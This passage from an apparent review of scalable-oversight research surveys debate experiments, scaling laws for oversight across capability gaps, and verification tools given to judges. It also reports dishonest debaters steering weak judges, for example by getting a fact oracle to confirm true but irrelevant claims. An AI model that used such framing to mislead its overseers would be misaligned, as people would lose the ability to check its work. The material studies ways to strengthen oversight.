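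Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, labelling a problem cost about 2 cents when the debate stopped after the first assessment, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. In theory, though, debate gets its power from the later exchanges, which narrow an argument that is too large for the judge to check. These problems were small enough for the judge to test a whole solution on one input, so there was little left to narrow. The result is therefore weak evidence about longer arguments, and it doesn't cover training, where the later speeches might still be useful.

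### From these judges to a human one

These results are good if the judge represents the older model that a laboratory would use, because Opus 4.5 judged its successor much better with a critic than without one. They are less encouraging if the judge represents a person facing a system far more capable than any human. The gains appeared with judges that were already capable, while Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge and in that respect the closest to such a person, gained nothing.

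To benefit from debate, judges needed to recognise a good objection and test it, which is a different skill from finding the answer. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still gained 14 points, while the gpt-oss judge solved more than half its problems and gained almost nothing. The threshold therefore shouldn't be defined as a certain ability to solve the problems.

A null result with a very weak model judge is poor evidence that people would gain nothing from debate. Many people who couldn't have written the tree program can draw the two possible trees with three points and see that neither has a total of 3. A small language model may fail at this because it summarises instead of checking or makes an arithmetic error, and a careful person may avoid both mistakes. People gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments, while weaker models did not.

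But the reply depends on the objection being one that a person can test. The tree example is easy to check once somebody suggests n = 3 and s = 3, and much harder if the critic only says that the lower bound looks doubtful. It also helps to know what the right answer should be. When judges approved a wrong answer to a puzzle, the reviewer found in 89% to 100% of cases that they had accepted the proposer's rule and checked only whether the grid followed it. A person could easily do the same with an explanation from a field they don't know, checking that every step follows from the theory they were given, with no way of seeing that the theory is wrong.

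Critics also make false objections. Depending on the pair, the critic rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of all programming debates. In the cases the reviewer examined from the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairs, the critic had often traced the code wrongly. On the puzzles, false objections occurred in less than 2% of debates, probably because a made-up rule is hard to square with several worked examples. A person judging a program would have to follow the critic's trace closely enough to find the error. Some programmers could do that but most other people couldn't, so only certain people check well, and only on certain tasks. Elasky and colleagues tested no people, so their results don't show how capable a human judge must be before debate helps.

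Five pairs are also very few for finding a threshold. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits the set, and they acknowledge that it is hard to separate from general ability. Among the three programming pairs, the one that gained had the strongest judge. Both puzzle pairs gained, and both used leading models of early 2026. Each judge also came from the same family as its debater. This may have made the debater's explanations unusually easy for the judge to follow, or made the judge likely to miss the same errors, and only pairs from different families could show which.

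A faulty answer key can also hide the effect of a good judge. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a widely used programming test, debate seemed to do harm. Judges approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The group traced much of this difference to faults in the test. An automated review found at least one fault in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. In one task, the instructions counted both the first and last day of a period, so 1 to 10 January was ten days, but the test accepted only nine. A judge that followed the instructions and approved a program that returned ten would be marked wrong.

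Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using debate to produce rewards, developers should test on a small sample of problems with known answers whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the claims it is given. This test would be easy to run for programming but hard for research plans, which have no answer key.

### How wide a gap can a judge bridge?

Each of those pairs gives a result for one judge and one debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how success changes with the gap between them. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the system it oversees has rating H, the overseer's chance of success is

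p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

Two equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 400 points behind succeeds once in 11 attempts, or about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, such as debate. Engels and colleagues relate that skill to a model's general ability, which they measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. They expect the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises steadily until it levels off, as it does for two players who both know how to draw every game of noughts and crosses. If judging follows this pattern, making a sufficiently weak judge a little stronger wouldn't help.

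To test debate, Engels and colleagues had 13 models judge one another's arguments on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. On three of the datasets, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters did not make the judge wrong more often. On the fourth, neither the judge's capability nor the debaters' made much difference. Engels and colleagues had expected debater capability to have no effect, because a model that argues better for the false answer also argues better for the true one, and the two effects roughly cancel.

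If that held for much stronger debaters, a judge of fixed ability would not do worse as the models it judged improved. This would be very good news for human judges, whose ability is more or less fixed. But the ratings measure how often the judge was right, not how much the debate helped. A more capable judge would know more of the answers without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether a judge did well because of the debate or because it didn't need one.

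Engels and colleagues also calculate the chance that oversight succeeds across a chain of models, each overseeing the next. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step. Adding steps narrows the gap between each model and its overseer but creates more opportunities to fail.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point lead over a system of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. The target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. With one model halfway between them, the overseer leads by 200 points at each of the two steps, so it has a 76% chance of winning each and a 58% chance of winning both. With three equal steps, the chance of winning all of them is slightly lower, at 56%.

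Intermediate models help only if the protocol gives the overseer an advantage over a target of equal general ability, and it would have to do so at each step. If the two are evenly matched instead, oversight across the 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% of the time in two.

Engels and colleagues used the lines they had fitted to the debate results to estimate that, with the best number of steps, debate has a 51.7% chance of success across a gap of 400 points. That is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking answers at random. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the debates were only 274 points apart on Chatbot Arena. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the position of today's models on those lines is unknown.

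Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. If a flaw in one model goes unnoticed, that model may be a worse judge than its rating suggests, making success at later steps less likely than calculated. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make errors grow or shrink along the chain, but they measured only single steps.

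## What do verification tools demand of the judge?

In the code debates, judges checked programs by tracing them on paper, so to speak, and the weaker ones made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried, as Elasky and colleagues observed. A computer could have run the same programs without mistakes. A code runner is one example of a verification tool, which is anything outside the argument that checks a claim. Giving such tools to a weak judge seems an obvious remedy, but running the check is only one part of using a tool. Somebody has to:

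1. pick the claim that matters,
2. put it as a query that the tool accepts,
3. run the tool,
4. read the output,
5. decide what the result means for the whole question.

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe judges that gather evidence before they decide, and write the process as a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is everything the judge has found by step t. The judge's policy π chooses the next check, aₜ. Ω carries out the check and returns a result, oₜ. The function u adds the result to what the judge knows, and g turns the final state into a verdict, ŷ. When the check is a tool call, the tool supplies only Ω. The judge supplies π, u and g, so even a perfect tool can't make up for a judge that chooses the wrong check or misreads the result. You et al. compared five judges of this kind on three benchmarks and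 found uneven gains over judges that only read what they receive. But those benchmarks mostly measured agreement with people's preferences, where outside evidence probably matters less than it does for facts.

### What each tool leaves to the judge

The tools in oversight experiments differ a lot in how much of this work they take over.

| Tool | Who picks the claim and words the query | What the tool returns | What the judge still has to decide |
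|---|---|---|---|
| Quote checker | The debater, by quoting | Whether the words are in the text | What the passage shows, and what the debater left out |
| Code runner | The judge or a critic, by choosing an input | The program's output | What the output should have been |
| Fact oracle | The judge | Yes, no or not addressed | Whether the fact bears on the question |
| Web search | The judge | A list of pages | Which page to trust and how it applies |
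| Proof checker | Whoever writes the formal statement | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the statement matches the original question |

The quote checker requires the least from the judge. In debates about a hidden story, software compares each quotation with the text and shows whether it is genuine. The judge does not have to choose a query, and the output is hard to misread, but the judge still has to interpret the passage. In the lighthouse example, the checker would confirm that the story says the oil can "rang hollow", but it would not reveal that the line describes the previous winter. It also does not detect omissions, so the consultants who obscured the relevant evidence in Michael and colleagues' study could have done so using only genuine quotations.

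A code runner does more of the calculation but leaves the judge more to decide. The program in the previous section should have reported that no tree with three points has a total of 3. Running it would immediately show that it prints a tree with a total of 5 instead, but somebody has to think of trying that input and know that a total of 3 is impossible. In the problem about blocking a circle, the judge already had the program's output right but was wrong about what it should have been, and a code runner would not have corrected that mistake.

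An execution trace, a record of how each variable changes as a program runs, can answer the whole question. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small pilots at New York University in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about code. The judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the right output with help from two debaters or one consultant. In the first pilot, debaters argued over whether one function returned 22 or 222. The only two wrong verdicts after debates were on that function, though anyone able to run it could have settled the question immediately.

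In the second pilot, the researchers produced execution traces but gave them only to the debaters. The debater arguing for the right output received the real trace, and the one arguing for the wrong output received a version that another copy of the same model, Claude 3 Opus, had altered to support that output. The researchers wanted the debaters to argue concretely about the values of variables. Giving the judge the real trace would have made the debate pointless, because the trace ends with the answer.

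### Searching without knowing what to look for

The judges in those pilots did have their own tool, a Bing search box. They made about two searches per debate and opened fewer than one web page on average. Several searched only for the name of a variable. Programmers make up variable names, so there is no definition to look up, as there is for a built-in function. Telling the two apart takes a little of the knowledge that the judges lacked.

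Judges sometimes relied on how consistent an argument was, although many debaters arguing for the correct answer also contradicted themselves. One judge rejected a consultant that had claimed 14 was less than 5. Another believed a consultant because it kept repeating that a list ended up as [0, 1, inf, 2]. The last value, the one in question, was correct, but running the published function gives 4 instead of infinity, and the judge had no way to notice the error.

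Judges nonetheless chose correctly in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot, and in 10 of 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The researchers took the high consultancy scores to mean that their dishonest models were too unconvincing for a valid test, so the judges may not have needed the search box. The researchers were still discouraged by how little the judges used it. They argued that a dishonest debater could invent a self-consistent version of the programming language, and that a judge who didn't know the real one couldn't object without outside information. In a realistic test, the outcome of a debate would often depend on a well-targeted search.

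A reader of the post suggested that the judge could ask both AIs what to search for. This is sensible because it gives the hardest part of the job to the debaters, who know the subject. An honest debater could name the page that documents a disputed function. However, the dishonest debater may propose a search that turns up true but irrelevant information.

### Proof checkers and the meaning of a statement

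A formal proof checker seems to avoid all this. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal language, so a judge can trust its verdict without following the proof, even if a debater submits one with a million lines.

The judge still has to know what the proof establishes. Suppose a debater claims that a program sorts lists of numbers, and supplies a proof that its output is always in increasing order. The checker accepts the proof, but a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy the proven statement, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The statement should also have included the condition that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The proof is valid, but the formal statement mistranslates the original claim, and the checker does not examine the translation.

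For a sorting program, most people could spot the missing condition once somebody put the statement into words. For a claim in advanced mathematics, or a claim that a system is safe, the formal statement may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong. A judge who can't follow the proof may not be able to follow the definitions either. Still, checking the definitions is a much smaller job than checking the proof, and a debate could help, since a critic could look for an absurd program or object that satisfies the definition.

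Software tests have the same weakness. Among BigCodeBench's faulty tasks, Elasky and colleagues found one in which three input files would all receive the same simplified name. A correct program has to give them different names so that they don't overwrite each other. The test passed only if all three names were identical, so every correct program failed. A judge with access to that test would have had a definite result, and no reason to suspect the test from the result alone.

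### When a test result settles the matter

Some tools can settle a disputed claim for a judge who understands very little. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) call a disputed requirement "groundable" when the reviewer has an independent check that can determine whether the requirement holds. They studied how much such a check helps models review patches (proposed changes to existing software).

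The main set contained 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python software. Official hidden tests showed that 101 were defective. The most common defect was an omission. In one case, a setting should have accepted only True and False, and the patch rejected anything not on the list (True, False). But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The patch looked reasonable and included its own test. When the smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the problem and the changed code for nine omissions of this sort, it accepted every patch.

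Guo and colleagues then gave reviewers two kinds of help. The first was an organised set of notes on the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, which nobody had checked. The second added the result of the official tests. On 122 patches that they had not used to design the experiment, the results were:

| Reviewer | Defects caught, notes only | Good patches rejected, notes only | Defects caught, with test result | Good patches rejected, with test result |
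|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With unchecked notes, reviewers that caught more defects also rejected more good patches. Showing reviewers the test result mostly removed that trade-off, even for the smallest model. But the same official tests determined which patches counted as correct, so the experiment in effect gave reviewers the answer and checked whether they could use it. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit, because nobody would have these tests for a real patch.

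Some reviewers still failed. Qwen 2.5 72B continued to reject nearly half of the correct patches. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its mistaken rejections in a repeat of the test, and in 173 of them the model contradicted the evidence it cited. It would claim that the relevant tests had failed and quote the line showing that they had passed. Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake on 10 of 61 correct patches in a separate set. In one case, the description of the original problem seems to have caused the error, because it explained at length how the software had failed before the patch.

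Reading a one-line result is the easiest part of using a tool, and a person would rarely get it wrong. Experiments that use a small model as the judge may therefore understate how well a human overseer would do at this step. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a result is decisive, ordinary software should act on it directly instead of passing it to a small model to interpret.

### The difficulty of producing a good check

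Without the official tests, someone has to write new ones. Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test for each patch from the problem description and the changed code. They kept a test only if it failed on the unpatched software because the required behaviour was missing, which showed that the test could at least detect the original problem.

If the patched software still failed such a test, the patch was defective 82% of the time. If it passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time. That is about the same as the share of acceptable patches among all those that changed any code, so a pass gave the reviewer almost no information. Both percentages are based on about 20 patches, but the difference is plausible because a test that covers one part of a requirement can reveal a fault in that part but can't show that the rest works. One generated test checked only some of the required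 behaviour and passed a defective patch. Another checked for more than the problem description specified, and even the official solution failed it.

The complete procedure combined these tests with automatic checks for errors the patch caused, and sent any undecided case to Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the good patches. Most of those rejections came from Llama.

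In an additional trial, GPT-4.1 could read files, search and run code over up to 12 turns. It averaged 0.9 tool commands per patch. It gave a verdict on only about half of the patches, but a smaller share of its verdicts were wrong than under the other procedure. So a model with a full set of tools may hardly use them, much like the people with the search box, and an experiment that reports only whether the judge had access to a tool leaves out how much the judge used it, which is important. This trial covered 60 patches with one attempt at each, so it shows little about what a reviewer trained to use tools could do.

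Reviewers caught far more errors when told what to look for. Guo and colleagues took 15 correct patches, deleted one necessary piece of logic from each, and measured how often reviewers noticed. Llama 3.1 8B caught 7% of the deletions with ordinary notes and 100% when the notes named the missing piece. GPT-4.1 went from 53% to 100%. In these cases, almost all the difficulty was in choosing which claim to check. A good critic in a debate could point the judge to that claim, provided the judge has some way to tell the critic's true objections from its false ones.

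### A fact oracle that helped the dishonest side

In a small experiment from 2026, the judge had to pick the claims itself. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of the governments, histories and disputes of three invented continents, and also write 106 questions about them. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Because the continents were invented, the judge couldn't know anything about them beforehand.

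Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description, debated each question over three rounds. The experimenter ran three debates per question, 318 in all. One judge was the same 70B model and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Neither judge could see the description, but after reading the debate they could send a limited number of queries to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that could read it. Each query had to ask whether the description supported an assertion, and the oracle was to answer yes, no or not addressed. The experimenter reused the same debates for every query budget, so the arguments did not change.

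The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% |
| 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse with the oracle than without it. For the 70B judge, dishonest wins rose from 6 to 30 when it could query the oracle twice. To find out why, the experimenter read debates that a judge had decided correctly without queries but wrongly with them, and found two types of failure.

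In one kind of mistake, the judge asked about a true or roughly true claim by the honest debater, the oracle answered no, and the judge lost confidence in the honest side. This pattern accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid but did not mention a dispute, so under the rules the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of no. The judge had also made the error more likely by combining two claims in one query. The oracle could easily have answered yes to a question about the payment alone.

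In the other, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its neighbour's. Suppose the dishonest debater mentions that the neighbour kept control of some mountain passes, and the oracle confirms this. The fact doesn't help the judge answer the question, but only the dishonest debater now has a confirmed statement. About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes were of this type.

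A better oracle would prevent the first failure but not the second, because the oracle worked perfectly in the second. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues more generally that an oversight procedure can verify the right claim and still let the other side choose how to frame the evidence. People are prone to this too. For example, a fact-check that confirms one of a politician's statements can easily make the others seem more believable.

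One response is to have the debaters find the decisive claim together before anyone checks it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the stronger models reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average accuracy gain of 12.9%. The protocol replaces adversarial persuasion with cooperation, and a model that wanted to mislead the judge might not cooperate in good faith.

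The oracle experiment has several limits. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the 70B judge was no weaker than the debaters, so it faced only an information gap. That judge was also right 98% of the time before it asked the oracle anything, so its accuracy could fall much further than it could rise. Such high accuracy is odd for questions about an invented world. The dishonest debaters may have argued badly, or the correct answers may have sounded more plausible from the start. The experiment didn't include a judge that saw only the question and the two answers, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

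The 318 debates also cover only 106 questions, each debated three times, so they provide less evidence than 318 independent debates would. In the extreme case where all three debates on each question ended the same way, the 70B judge's increase would be from 2 questions to about 10. That would still be a noticeable change, but the 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% after one query could easily be chance.

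With 20 queries, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. This doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none, because at the judge's 1.9% error rate without queries, we would expect fewer than one mistake in 39 debates. It may still mean that a judge with enough queries can recover from an early misstep. The 8B judge ran out of room for text before it could ask 20 queries, another drawback of the tool that testing only a stronger judge would miss.

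### Why an experimenter might withhold tools

These results bear on whether a judge in an oversight experiment should have any tools. There are three reasons to think a tool makes the experiment less realistic.

A strong judge can hide how much skill a tool requires. GPT-4.1 read the official test results without a mistake, so an experiment that used only GPT-4.1 would suggest that reading them takes no skill, but Qwen 2.5 72B did make mistakes. A strong judge can also hide the skill needed to choose queries, word them and keep track of the answers. If the human overseers whom the judge represents would struggle with these tasks, using a capable model as the judge makes the oversight method look more effective than it is.

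The tool may also close the gap that the experiment is meant to study. A judge with enough queries to an oracle can reconstruct the hidden text, and Elasky and Nakasako note that debate's advantage in such experiments disappears once the judge has full access to the text. Similarly, a code runner gives the judge the answer when the question is what a function returns. In both cases the judge may score well with little help from the debaters.

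Finally, the work that people most want to oversee may have no such tool. No test suite can check a research plan, and no oracle can verify a claim about what a more capable AI system will do after its release. If a protocol succeeds only because a reliable tool settles the decisive claim, its success is little evidence that it would work on such tasks.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues kept their calculator from the judge because they wanted a new way to make the debaters stronger than the judge, besides giving them more information or using a better model. A system far beyond human ability would presumably have better tools as well as better judgement. They chose a calculator because it suited school mathematics, and they suggest code execution, web search and formal verification for later experiments. They average each protocol's scores over agents with and without the calculator, so those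 averages don't show how much difference the calculator made.

A calculator might not have helped the judge much. The model that wrote the wrong answers was instructed to avoid simple addition errors, which would look implausible from a debater with a calculator, and to prefer mistakes of understanding. One suggested mistake was to read "4 more than last time" as meaning that last time was 4 more. If last time was 7, the correct calculation is 7 + 4 = 11, and the misreading gives 7 − 4 = 3. A calculator would confirm both calculations, so the judge has to notice which one the problem calls for.

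Judges in other code debates also could not run code. Elasky and colleagues showed their judges the problem, the proposed solution and, in most conditions, the speeches, and used the hidden tests only to score the verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako's earlier experiments used PyTest, a program that runs software tests, in the same way. The New York University judges had web search but could not run the function.

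The hidden tests are the answer key, which is an obvious reason to keep them from a judge. That reason doesn't apply to a code runner that lets the judge try its own inputs, at least when the question is whether a whole program is correct. With a code runner, the judges would have avoided their tracing errors but would still have had to choose a revealing input and work out the right output. It would also have tested more directly whether they could use a critic's objection, without also testing their arithmetic.

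### Why real overseers would have them

Withholding tools is unrealistic too. Someone who reviews code at work can run it, and someone who checks a factual claim can look it up. A laboratory that used last year's model to judge this year's would have no reason to make the older model trace programs by hand. You et al. point out that some verdicts depend on facts outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database after an AI agent has changed it. Even the most capable judge cannot confirm such a change by reading the agent's account of it.

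Even the debates that hid the story from the judge gave the judge a quote checker. Experimenters who accept that tool already accept that an overseer can have some fixed reference, so the disagreement is over how much the tool should do.

Which tools are realistic depends on whom the judge represents. If the judge is the older model that a laboratory would actually use, it should have whatever tools the laboratory would give it, and any reduction in the gap is a real advantage. If the judge stands for a person overseeing work that nobody fully understands, its tools should settle only the kinds of claims that people could still settle in that position. A code runner could be reasonable in that second kind of experiment, as long as a few test runs don't decide the whole question.

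### Separating the tool's contribution from the protocol's

Either way, an experimenter can measure how much of a good result comes from the tool by testing four conditions. The numbers here are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% | 70% |
| Judge after a debate | 65% | 75% |

Debate alone adds 10 points and the tool alone adds 15, but together they add 20 rather than 25. This suggests that debate and the tool partly help the judge in the same way. If debate helped the judge use the tool, by pointing out what to check, one would expect debate to add more for a judge with the tool than for one without it, but it adds only 5 points for a judge with the tool. An experimenter who compared only a judge with neither and a judge with both might attribute the whole 20-point gain to debate.

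The oracle experiment had only the bottom row of this table, so it can't show whether the oracle would have helped a judge who had heard no debate. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) came closer to the full comparison, but it tested a code reviewer, not a debate. A small model looked for 11 backdoors, hidden weaknesses that Winninger had inserted in a program. Winninger varied whether the code followed strict rules on its organisation and whether the reviewer had a simple tool for consulting its documentation. The reviewer found 6 backdoors with neither and 10 with both, and each contributed independently. This is the right design, but with only 11 backdoors, the size of each contribution is very uncertain.

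Further conditions could show which part of using the tool causes problems. An expert could choose the queries for the judge, and if the verdicts improved, the judge had been picking the wrong claims. A person could correct the oracle's answers before the judge saw them, to show how much harm came from a faulty tool. Guo and colleagues tested reading in a similar way by giving the reviewer official test results, a decisive check that the reviewer only had to act on.

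The comparison should also account for how much reading each condition requires. GPT-4.1 with its own tools read 58 to 84 times as much text per patch as the reviewer in the automatic procedure, not counting the text used to write the tests. A model can read that much for a modest price, but a person who had to read tens of thousands of words of files and output before each verdict would soon stop checking, or would check only the cases that already looked suspicious.

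## Do model judges respond to AI arguments as people do?

A model judge that stands in for a person should change its mind when a person would. Few researchers have tested people and models on the same AI arguments. In one such experiment, people gained more from debate than most models did, and in another, the best model judges were more accurate than people.

### The same debates before people and models

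Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each false statement fits a broader false belief, such as the belief that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft that flies reliably. In that example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which restricted an existing market. The false one is that the United States funded exploratory research and then abandoned the idea as unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, with up to 100 words per speech. On the supersonic pair, one copy pointed to Concorde, and the other argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

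The 507 human judges were spread over five experiments, and the main debate result comes from 92 of them, who chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. Before the debate 38 were right (41.3%), and afterwards 53 were (57.6%). In consultancy, where 80 people heard from one model, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39.

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the starting accuracy of 41.3% is unusually low, and the 53 correct verdicts out of 92 after debate are not reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. In the experiments on group decisions, another 232 people read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 59%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than chance. About 10 points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than 16.

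Eight models judged the same debates, with the speeches in both orders. The table compares the 92 people with the five commercial models when the models had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
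| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only the changes for people and GPT-5.2 were significant. The three small open models all did worse after the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Of these three falls, only Gemma's was significant.

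### Why a smaller gain doesn't mean a worse judge

The models were far more accurate than the people at the start. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned its right answers at about the same rate as people did (10% and 11%), but it had 162 right answers to lose and only 28 mistakes to correct. If it had also corrected its mistakes at the human rate of 35%, it would have corrected ten and still lost 17 right answers, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 82%. A judge that started with Sonnet's accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates as those people would therefore also have seemed to do worse because of debate.

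This calculation is a bit unfair to people, because many of their right answers must have been guesses, and someone who knows an answer should be harder to talk out of it. But it shows that the change in accuracy is a poor measure of how a judge handles arguments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose only a third as much as people's, yet it corrected a larger share of its mistakes and hardly ever abandoned a right answer.

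Carro and colleagues say that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge doesn't have. In the hidden-story debates, model judges started near chance and gained about as much as people. The facts about supersonic aircraft, by contrast, were probably in the models' training text.

Gemma's large fall has a different explanation. Gemma and Llama both strongly favoured whichever argument they read first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. In the runs with implanted beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. An experimenter who used Gemma in place of people would conclude that debate does harm, when most of the harm came from a bias unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Averaging over both orders, the usual precaution, stops the bias from favouring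 one side, but the judge still gives many verdicts that don't depend on what the debaters wrote.

The capability gap also varied from judge to judge, and nobody measured it precisely. Carro and colleagues chose judges that ranked below Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks, and they assume the gap was largest for people and the small open models. They suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater to benefit and the small models too weak. But people gained and Gemma lost, although both were supposedly far behind the debater, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the results. A judge's ability to follow up on an objection probably matters more, as in the programming debates.

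Finally, no outside expert checked the statements. Errors in the answer key would lower the scores of knowledgeable judges most, since a judge who guessed would still average 50%. Some verdicts counted as a model abandoning the truth could be the model correctly changing its mind where the key was wrong, though there is no evidence of how often this happened.

### Beliefs set by a prompt

To give the model judges a starting point more like the human one, Carro and colleagues told half of them to hold the true general belief about a topic and half to hold the false one. The judges' accuracy before the debates then dropped to about 50%.

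With these instructions, two models improved significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Those gains are close to the 10-point gain across all 324 people. The other three commercial models barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate when they started with a false belief, falling from 13.1% to 8.1% and from 16.7% to 5.6%, respectively. Among the 45 people who started with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, although the group was too small for this change to be significant by itself.

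The prompt told the judge to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have followed the first instruction more closely, so the result doesn't show that it was stubborn. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of these results may reflect how models follow instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

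A prompted belief also affects a model's answers more than a real belief affects a person's. Before the debates, people's answers to the specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models with a prompted belief. Someone who has never heard of Concorde may still guess correctly about American policy, but a model told that supersonic aircraft don't exist will nearly always answer in line with that belief.

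The consultancy results show how misleading an average can be here. They compare the 80 people with Claude Sonnet 4 under the belief prompts.

| Judge | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People with a true general belief | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| People with a false general belief | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all runs | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| Claude told the true general belief | 92.0% | 75.0% |
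| Claude told the false general belief | 11.0% | 21.0% |

The two averages are almost identical, which makes Claude look like a better stand-in for people than it was. Both groups of people became slightly less accurate, while Claude lost many right answers in one group and gained some in the other. It seems to have moved towards whatever the consultant argued, which was false half the time.

### Model judges that did better than people

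*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had a more favourable result for model judges. Its human judges were Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, and the debaters were copies of GPT-4o that could cite real web pages, including unreliable ones. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

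The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and answers to questions about the pandemic. These judges scored 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't, so their lead over people hardly depended on debaters tailoring their arguments.

Oddly, the judge became more accurate when it pretended to be someone less accurate, probably because the persona left the model's knowledge mostly intact. For example, distrusting vaccines doesn't commit anyone to an answer on whether droplets from talking can hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes, which was one of the claims. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the prompted belief directly favored one of the two answers. This difference might explain why similar prompts produced such different results, but nobody has tested it.

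The study also measured how often the model reached the same verdict as a person on the same claim. Without a persona, GPT-4o's accuracy after debates was nearly identical to people's, yet the two agreed on only 67.9% of verdicts. Some of that agreement would occur anyway. Two unrelated judges who are each right 70% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

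or 58% of cases. GPT-4o was therefore about 10 points better than an unrelated judge of the same accuracy. With personas, agreement after debates was 66.1%, against about 61% expected for two unrelated judges at those accuracies. The persona made GPT-4o a better judge without making its verdicts after debates any more human. It did help in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

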